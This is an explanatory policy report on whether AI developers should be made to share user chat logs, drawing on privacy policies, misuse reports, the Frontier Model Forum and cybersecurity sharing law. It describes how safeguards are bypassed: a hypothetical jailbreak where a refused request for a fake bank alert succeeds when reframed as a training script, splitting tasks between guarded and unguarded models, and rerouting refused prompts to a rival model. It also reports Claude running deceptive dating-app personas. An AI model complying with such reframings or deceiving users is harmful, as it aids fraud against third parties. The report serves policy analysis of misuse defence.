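# Should AI developers be required to share user interaction logs with each other?

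## What interaction logs contain and what a duty to share them could mean

An interaction log is a stored record of what a user typed into an AI chatbot and what the model answered, along with any related files, account details and technical data. Developers, meaning the companies that train AI models and offer them to users, use these logs to run their services, train later models and look for misuse. Each developer sees only its own logs, so if a fraudster gets a little help from each of three companies' chatbots, each company has only part of the evidence.

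A sharing duty would legally require developers to pass logs, or information drawn from them, to other developers or to a body that serves them. The hope is that what one company discovers could also protect people from misuse of other companies' models. Lawmakers can learn from older arrangements. Cybersecurity firms exchange warnings about attackers, health systems pool patient records for research, and a US court has ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Chatbot logs are more sensitive than most of this data. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that hundreds of millions of people confide symptoms, money worries and legal plans to systems that no rule of professional secrecy covers. How intrusive a duty would be depends largely on which parts of the logs it covers.

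### One conversation and its log

Suppose Rob Pickering, an invented user, pays for a monthly chatbot subscription. Late one evening he uploads a spreadsheet of 212 names and mobile numbers and asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank's fraud department. The model refuses, and refuses again when he pleads that he is behind with the rent and his mother is on dialysis. He then presents the job as a script for a bank's staff-training video. This time the model searches the web for the wording of the bank's alerts and writes the message.

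The main part of the log is the text of his three prompts, the two refusals and the final answer. Before these are the system instructions, which the developer writes to tell the model how to behave and which users do not normally see. The log also contains the spreadsheet, the tool call (the request that the model sent to a search engine) and the search results. Some developers also keep the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps" among the data that Google collects from its Gemini chatbot, along with information from any outside app that the user has connected.

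Other entries tie the text to a person. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, in the version of 18 May 2026, lists the user's name, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. The company also collects the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser, device identifiers and the time of each request.

The developer also adds material to the logs. An automated classifier that rates conversations for signs of misuse may have given Pickering's a high score for fraud. An employee who then read it may have added a note that it was probably bank impersonation and that a safeguard had failed. Christakis counts such scores as part of a user's "interaction data", together with the "memory" in which some chatbots store facts about a user for later conversations. That memory could well include the mother's dialysis.

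This one log contains information on at least 214 people, but only Pickering accepted the developer's terms by having the conversation. A scheme that relied on the user's consent would not require consent from the others.

### How developers use and keep logs

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University compared what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell users about privacy. By some estimates, these six US developers together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The team gathered 28 documents: the main privacy policies as they stood in May 2025, plus the sub-policies and help pages they found by following links and opening new accounts. They coded the documents by hand, and a second person checked each coder's work. Their categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law, with some from the European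 Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is uneven. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their comparison table marks Amazon as "not specified". Anthropic is included only because of a change that took effect in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as letting users opt in, whereas King and colleagues count it as training by default that users must switch off. Business customers' chats are generally left out of training unless the customers agree.

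The team found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Four developers appeared to train on minors' chats, although the team inferred this for three of them because their policies described no separate treatment for teenagers. All of these findings concern what companies reserve the right to do, and their actual practices may be narrower.

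More recent sources mostly agree. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* examined the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2026, and found that all five train on users' conversations by default. It also found that at least two of them let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override a user's opt-out for the whole conversation, without a warning. That September, James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026), published on the technology site Engadget, listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Users can opt out of training on several of these services, but Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) cautions that opting out does not erase what they have already shared.

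People also read some of these chats, and all five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to allow this. OpenAI says its staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Having people read chats for safety is therefore an established practice inside companies, and a sharing duty would change who else sees what they find.

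How much a developer would have to share depends on how long it keeps its logs. The retention periods below come from Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, with some details from the companies' other policies.

| Developer | Saved chats | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer where security or law requires; no fixed limit |
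| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Up to three years |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Within 30 days on business plans | Up to two years for the text, seven for the classifier scores |

Even if Pickering deleted his conversation the next morning, each company could keep a flagged copy under its rules. Anthropic applies its two-year and seven-year limits to business products too, so business customers' exemption from training does not cover misuse records. But if no one flags misuse in a temporary Gemini chat within 72 hours, there may be no text left to share.

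Some services process requests on the company's servers without storing them. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes two, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's new Incognito Chat. A duty to share existing logs would not cover conversations on these services. Covering them would also require a duty to keep logs, which would be much more intrusive.

### Five things a duty could cover

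The mildest duty would cover only aggregate statistics. A developer might report that its classifiers flagged 3,400 requests for bank-impersonation messages in October, 50% more than in September. Other developers would learn that this kind of fraud is growing and could tighten their safeguards, but the figure would not help them recognise Pickering, whose request is one of the 3,400.

A signal is a short item that points to misuse without including the conversation: an account identifier, a description of behaviour, or a payment hash. The hash is a code computed from a card number, which lets two companies discover that they have the same customer without exchanging the number. Pickering's signal might consist of hashes of his card and phone number plus the line "bank-impersonation texts, uploaded contact list". It would leave out his mother and the 212 strangers. It would still be an accusation,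 and if he really was making a training video, several companies would now hold a false accusation against him.

A duty could also cover attack prompts. The training-video story was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A trick that worked on one model is an obvious one to try on another, and to try it developers need its wording, but not Pickering's name, the bank's name or the spreadsheet.

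Other developers would learn more from whole conversations with the identities removed. They could see that Pickering asked outright, was refused, pleaded, and only then changed his story, a sequence that a single prompt does not show. But removing identities is difficult. If the developer replaces his name with "user 4471" and keeps the key, the data are pseudonymised, and anyone who gets the key can trace him. Anonymised data have been altered so far that nobody can reasonably identify the people in them. European data-protection law generally treats pseudonymised data as personal data but does not cover anonymised data.

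It is hard to tell whether a conversation has been fully anonymised. A neighbour might recognise a man who is behind on his rent and whose mother is on dialysis, even with every name blacked out. King and colleagues consider it debatable whether anyone can fully anonymise chat data, and they cite reporters who identified at least one person from chat data that contract workers for Meta had shared with them. The main risk at this level is re-identification, which means working out whom a supposedly anonymous record belongs to. Rules such as k-anonymity, which requires each released record to match at least k people on chosen attributes, are meant to limit that risk.

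Sharing raw logs is the most extensive form the duty could take. The recipient would get the 212 phone numbers, the card details, the IP address, the reviewer's note and every word about the mother, as well as the model's answers. With enough of those answers, a competitor could train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. A duty to hand over raw logs in bulk would therefore transfer some of a developer's commercial work along with its users' private information.

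These five levels are ordered by how much of the conversation leaves the developer, not by how easily someone could identify Pickering. A signal is meant to identify him, while a well-trimmed attack prompt may contain nothing about him. A lawmaker who chose signals over attack prompts to protect privacy could therefore expose more people.

### Who receives the data, and on what terms

People who favour "sharing logs" may have different recipients in mind. Pickering's signal could go directly to rival developers, to a government agency, or to a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives, checks and passes on information between developers. A rival might use the information commercially, and an agency might open a criminal investigation. A clearinghouse could in principle catch mistakes before anyone acts on them, but it would also be another place from which the information could be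 stolen.

A duty to share is also different from permission to share, and developers already claim a good deal of permission. In its May 2026 policy, OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data, including information about a user's interactions, with "industry peers" where the law allows. Its grounds include detecting fraud, protecting the public, and OpenAI's own judgement that someone has broken its terms. The company also receives information from "trusted security and safety partners". OpenAI could apparently already pass on a signal about a user like Pickering. A duty would remove the choice, which matters mainly for developers that would rather not share.

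What the law should cover depends on its aim. For safety, recipients need the rare bad conversations, or information drawn from them. The order against Google aimed to promote competition, which requires giving rivals ordinary interactions in bulk so they can improve their products. Safety arguments for sharing Pickering's log do very little to justify sharing ordinary logs, such as requests for recipes.

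No law in force in early December 2026 appears to require developers to share chat logs with each other for safety. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, but *Regulating the Frontier*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes these as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have developers report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department rather than to each other, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

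China restricts the sharing of logs with other companies under measures on human-like chatbots that came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The measures apply to companion services, which imitate a human personality and offer emotional support, but exempt work assistants, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Providers may not give users' interaction data to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the rights holder explicitly consents, GMT8 Press reported in April 2026. The exception for other laws leaves room for a future sharing duty.

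## Establishing the need: misuse that one developer cannot see alone

The safety argument for sharing logs begins with the possibility that a harmful project will look harmless when split into parts. Suppose Rob Pickering asks one chatbot how banks usually word their fraud alerts, a second to tidy a list of 212 mobile numbers, and a third to build a web page with a login form. Bank staff, shopkeepers and students make requests like these every day, so only someone who saw all three would suspect fraud.

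A sharing duty would stop Pickering only if he spread the work over several companies and each company's part looked too innocent to act on. Someone would then have to connect the records, recognise what they added up to, and act before the texts went out. There is good evidence that people who misuse AI turn to more than one company's models, but much less evidence that pooled records would have caught them sooner.

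Most of what the public knows about this misuse comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. The cases follow three patterns: a banned user moves to a rival developer, a user divides one task between models from different developers, or one organisation runs the same campaign against many developers.

### A banned user who moves to a rival

A warning would most obviously help when a banned user starts again on another developer's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a possible example. In 2024 OpenAI shut down "A2Z", a covert influence operation (an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it). The next year Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and its published report helped OpenAI link that operation to the same actor. It is not clear that the ban caused the actor to move. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using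 multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took the link as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case in Kenya that began when OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform. Anthropic searched its own records and found a user who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The tweets were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, and many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic removed the account. This is very close to what supporters of a sharing duty hope for, but the stakes were low. Anthropic put the operation in the lowest of six categories for reach because the posts had not influenced any real people.

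A more dangerous case involved much faster switching between models. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had built software that sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines.

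Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected developers and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days. A signal might help a rival recognise this platform, but a person reviewing signals one at a time could not keep up with software that reroutes prompts automatically. The platform also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, so there may have been no logs of those exchanges to share.

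Many banned users return to the company that banned them. The people behind "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024, came back to ChatGPT. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news in bulk rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Sharing between companies would do little about this, because the company that needs the information already has it.

### A task divided between models

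Researchers described the danger of splitting a task between models before companies had documented much of it. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that someone could combine a strong, well-guarded model with a weaker, less guarded one and get harmful results far more often than from either alone. The strong model did the difficult but harmless parts of the task, and the weaker one did the parts the strong one would refuse. The models they tested are long out of date, but their conclusion still matters because it means a developer can test its own model thoroughly and miss what people can do by combining it with others.

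The largest such case in Anthropic's report is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were invented personas run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for messages with coins bought in the app. The remaining profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures.

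Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the deception, because the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. It still worked out the scheme, including the jobs done by other companies' models, and then told those companies. It apparently did this by examining many conversations and the accounts behind them. It does not mention using its rivals' logs, although pooled logs are meant to solve exactly this kind of problem. The other companies gained more from the exchange, since a request to suggest three friendly replies reveals almost nothing.

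OpenAI has described cases in which it could see only part of a group's misuse. The "Stop News" group used ChatGPT to write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video model. A Chinese-language group that wrote phishing emails (messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or other information) asked ChatGPT about automating the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm which other models either group used. Records from the other companies could have shown this, but OpenAI had enough evidence to ban both groups without them.

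Pooling is supposed to help most with what OpenAI calls the "gray zone", where requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. More records would provide more context but would also include many more innocent people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. A search of pooled logs for messages impersonating banks would therefore find many people who had received one and wanted to know whether it was real.

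People also divide tasks within a single service. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons split its work across many Claude sessions so that no one session revealed its purpose. Claude refused nine of an Iranian user's ten openly malicious requests, but the user then had more success by breaking the work into small web-development jobs. In both cases, Anthropic had records of all the work done with Claude. A company that misses a pattern in its own logs may do no better with more logs, so lawmakers should ask how well each developer connects its own records before requiring it to collect other companies' records.

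### One campaign against many developers

The best-documented campaigns against several developers involve distillation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Anthropic published the most detailed disclosure in February 2026, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account.

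Between May and July, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, far more than those earlier numbers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another. Some of the accounts also appeared to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because companies often buy access through the same resellers.

Some campaigns clearly used models from more than one US developer. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, first tried to get cybersecurity training data from Anthropic's Fable model. The attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards, so Zhipu turned to another US developer's top model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. If either developer had identified the reseller's accounts, it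 could have helped the other by describing how those accounts behaved.

It is less obvious how much this matters for safety. Anthropic argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without the safeguards that prevent misuse. It also says its research shows that the resulting model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, even a campaign that collects ordinary coding answers poses some danger. Zhipu's search for cybersecurity skills is a more direct concern.

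Toner's account suggests the concern was more commercial. The US companies objected because the other firms were training competing models, which broke the US companies' terms of service. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely use the technique. Toner thought it was unclear from public information how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, but she thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

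Distillation matters for safety when it speeds up the arrival of capable, poorly guarded models. If a rival distilled Claude and then added excellent safeguards, Anthropic would still have lost valuable work, but most of the safety concern would be gone. A company that built an equally capable model from scratch and released it with no safeguards would create the danger without copying anything. How much distillation speeds up the arrival of such models is uncertain, and the number of exchanges does not measure it.

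Developers also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, so the law may not need to force them. They would not need to exchange conversations either, since Anthropic detects the resellers partly from account metadata and irregular activity. Exchanging conversations could also harm users. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, some of which contained names, email addresses and company data. If Anthropic passed those logs to OpenAI, it would expose people who may never have known that Anthropic had their conversations.

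The report also describes a criminal campaign that did not involve copying models. A Russian-speaking group tricked one AI company's testing system into handing over its API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The group then tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. A quick warning from the first victim could have helped the rest. They needed a technical description of the attack. Cybersecurity firms already exchange such descriptions, which contain nobody's chatbot history.

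### Tumbler Ridge

A mass shooting has done the most to bring chatbot records into public debate. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed five students and a teacher at a school and then herself. She had already killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. About two dozen other people were injured. Bond (2026) reported these details from the authorities' account in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

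OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after its automated system flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered going to the police and decided against it. About a dozen employees took part in the discussion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but said it would refer the same account to the police under its current rules.

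After the ban, the future attacker opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting people who return after a ban did not catch her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave the information to the police.

Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended contacting the police and that its public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part and says the executive whom the plaintiffs blame was not involved. British Columbia has also sued and claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s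 chat history*).

A duty to share with other developers would probably not have changed much. The second account was also with OpenAI, which already had the information needed to find it. Neither O'Leary's letter nor Bond's report mentions an account with any other AI company. A warning to Google or Anthropic in June 2025 might have led them to watch for her, but it would not have stopped her from using ChatGPT.

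There is no public evidence that she used a rival's chatbot, but sharing could have mattered if she had. If she had talked about violence there too, the two developers might together have decided to call the police when neither would have done so alone. A law could also set a lower threshold for warning another developer than for calling the police, since a closer look at an account does less harm to an innocent person than a visit from armed officers. OpenAI's ban would have been an obvious trigger for such a warning.

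The failures in this case point to other remedies, such as a duty to report serious threats to the police and better detection of banned users who return. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Even a call to the police might not have been enough. CP24 reported that the police had already dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. A call would have given them new information, but nobody can say with confidence what they would have done with it.

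### How often misuse crosses between developers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the share of banned users who also used a rival's model for the same purpose, a figure a lawmaker would want. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025 and wrote that it was "increasingly" seeing several models in use, but did not say in how many cases. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations in detail and connects one, the Kenyan operation, to another named AI developer. Anthropic also thinks the Bangladeshi operator probably used other companies' models to make images.

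The published cases could exaggerate how often misuse crosses between companies, because both companies select what they publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An elaborate scheme using three companies' models is more likely to appear in such a report than a request to one chatbot for a fake invoice. Developers may also be glad to mention that a rival's model did part of the work.

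They could also understate it. A developer usually learns about a second model only if the user mentions it, leaves traces of it in code, or attracts another company's attention. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of a study of 832 accounts, warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity in that study, but its records cannot show how much of the same activity continued on other companies' models. Someone who divided a task between models so well that no company noticed would not appear in any report.

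A small trial could provide a better estimate. Several developers could give a clearinghouse hashes of the payment and phone details of accounts they had banned for serious misuse, and the clearinghouse could count the matches. A high count would strengthen the case for a duty to share, but a low count would be harder to interpret because serious offenders often hide who they are. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, so the account details in those logs would identify the victims of the theft. A single reseller account that Anthropic investigated carried traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Descriptions of behaviour may work better than identities for these offenders, although descriptions are harder to match.

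Organisations other than AI developers may hold the missing evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) stresses that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. Outside investigators gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told Apple and Google, which run the app stores, how the apps avoided review. If Pickering sent 212 fraudulent texts, his mobile network would probably know more about them than a second chatbot company. A duty to share logs only between AI developers would leave these organisations out.

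### Models that leave no log with their maker

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer does not receive the prompts and so has no log to share. Another company may run the model for customers over the internet and keep logs, but a requirement that covered only developers would not apply to that company.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped his work with Claude but did not affect the finished system, because it runs on local models inside the customer's own facilities.

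OpenAI encountered a similar limit when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described a much larger effort that used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. If OpenAI had warned other US developers, they might have blocked the group from their services, but they could not have stopped it from using models already on its own computers.

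Logs from hosted services still have value despite these cases. The Malian consultant relied on Claude for the engineering, and Anthropic could see him doing it even though it could not stop the finished product. If Anthropic had discovered him earlier, a warning to other developers might have made it harder for him to find a replacement. Sharing is likely to help most while offenders still need a hosted model for some difficult part of the work. Pickering's fake bank alert, however, is simple enough that a modest downloadable model could write it on his laptop, and no developer would have a record of the request.

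## Checking what existing exchanges of threat information achieve

OpenAI apparently told Anthropic about the repeat offender in Kenya voluntarily. AI developers, cybersecurity firms, social media companies and banks all exchange warnings without being legally required to. A sharing duty would add little if these exchanges already stop enough misuse. If they don't, the reason matters, because a duty could bring in companies that don't share warnings now, but it could also leave everyone with too many useless ones.

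### The AI developers' own exchange

The best-known exchange between AI developers takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The makers of Grok and DeepSeek are not members.

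The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out the agreement's three categories. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses that let people get round a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and this category includes information about who may be behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

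The agreement would cover Rob Pickering's training-video story, which is a jailbreak, but probably not Pickering himself. It covers threats to AI models, whereas he threatens bank customers. The Forum also limits it to serious risks to national security and public safety, and a man with 212 phone numbers is a small risk by that standard. Most ordinary crime falls outside the agreement, however well it works.

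Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. They can improve their detection systems, test their own models or create artificial training examples that close a known gap. They may not use a rival's information to make a better product. A requirement to share logs would need a similar limit and someone to enforce it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the first year of the exchange. Members shared information in all three categories, including whole collections of jailbreaks. They also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve good or bad ends. The Forum planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other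 frontier developers. Three months later, it called the first year's results "promising" and said it was still working on the expansion.

Neither document gives any numbers. Outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks the members shared, which companies supplied them, how quickly the others fixed the same weakness or whether anyone's misuse stopped as a result. The Forum says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it represents the companies whose work it is judging. The good reasons for keeping a list of working jailbreaks secret do not apply to a count of them. A lawmaker could therefore require the members to publish basic figures, or show them to an auditor, before deciding whether to make anyone share more.

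The exchange may also have a commercial use. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the three companies have been using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The agreement's categories do not name distillation, though it could count as unauthorised access. All three companies stand to lose money from distillation, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would make the same effort to stop a fraudster whose victims are someone else's customers.

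### Two US government plans

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre. It would be the first such centre for a technology rather than a sector such as energy, and it would probably pass warnings between AI companies, the government and operators of essential services. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government and that there was no timeline, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already set up. The government does not appear to have opened the centre since.

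In July 2026 the White House announced a coordination group of AI developers and companies that provide essential services, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Advanced models can now find large numbers of software weaknesses, and the group is meant to share these findings so that companies can coordinate their response without duplicating work. It includes developers of open models, but the White House cyber director did not say which. The government does not appear to have published any results from the group.

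In November President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Geller (2026) pointed out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, which runs the government's existing exchange of cyber warnings, has been absent from public discussion of the task force.

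These plans mainly concern attacks on computer systems. A warning about a user who writes fraudulent text messages has no obvious place in them.

### Cybersecurity and the 2015 Act

Cybersecurity firms have exchanged warnings for much longer, and many sectors have a sharing centre of the kind the government wants for AI. If a hospital receives an infected email, for example, it can send its sector's centre the address of the server that sent the email and a hash of the attachment. The centre passes these on so that other hospitals can block them, and the first hospital doesn't need to share patient records or the rest of the email.

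The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may share a "cyber threat indicator" with other companies or the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, even if other laws would forbid it. An indicator is information that describes or identifies an attacker's methods or a weakness in a system. The Act exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding. Under the Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules.

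Before sharing, a company must look for personal information that is not directly related to the threat and remove it, by hand or with software. This protects users only in part, because the company can leave in personal details that are directly related to the threat or that it doesn't know at the time are personal. If the Act covered Pickering's case, the company would have to remove the mention of his mother's dialysis but could probably leave in his phone number.

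Sharing under the Act is voluntary. According to a summary by the policy site PolicyRisk, the Act does not let a federal agency require companies to share indicators, and companies that don't take part incur no liability. The Act is therefore a model for allowing AI developers to share information, but not for requiring them to.

It is also unclear how much AI misuse the Act covers. A cybersecurity threat must endanger an information system, though the Act's definition of threat indicators includes ways of tricking users into defeating their own security. A fake bank alert that collects passwords might therefore qualify. One that persuades people to transfer money is a harder case, and the Act mostly does not cover political tweets, virus research or threats of violence. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. He told Roll Call that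 one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that the Act would benefit from an update on issues such as distillation.

Congress has struggled to keep the Act in force. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), it expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions in government funding bills. The blog Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two gaps in its protection. The latest extension, reported in September in DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), ends on 11 December 2026.

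Many legislators in both parties support a ten-year renewal of the Act, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to extend the protections.

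The gaps in legal protection offer a rough test of how much companies depend on it. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one man's impression, and his members had already committed to sharing, but it suggests that established exchanges can survive a short time without legal protection. A new exchange between AI developers would be more like the new organisations that may have been discouraged.

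### What the auditors counted

CISA runs a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes cyber threat indicators between its participants in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general, reports that the number of shared items rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, which looks like a success.

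Almost all of the increase came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and passed on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. Because it added more than 4 million items to each, the total may count many items twice.

The number of participants in the system fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and the number outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The Record, reporting on an earlier audit, noted that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The system costs about $1 million a month to run.

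It is harder to say what this spending achieves. The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of the system, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found it useful. Organisations that answer an auditor are probably keener on the system than those that do not, so this is weak evidence of its value. The audit reports how many items were shared and how many organisations were connected, but neither figure shows how many attacks the items stopped.

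The Treasury Department works on a much smaller scale. Its inspector general's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) reviewed 118 notices and reports that one Treasury office sent to the financial sector and other partners over two years, and found no personal information in any of them. Staff wrote or selected them by hand, about one a week, so a bank's security team could read them all, which nobody could do with 10 million indicators.

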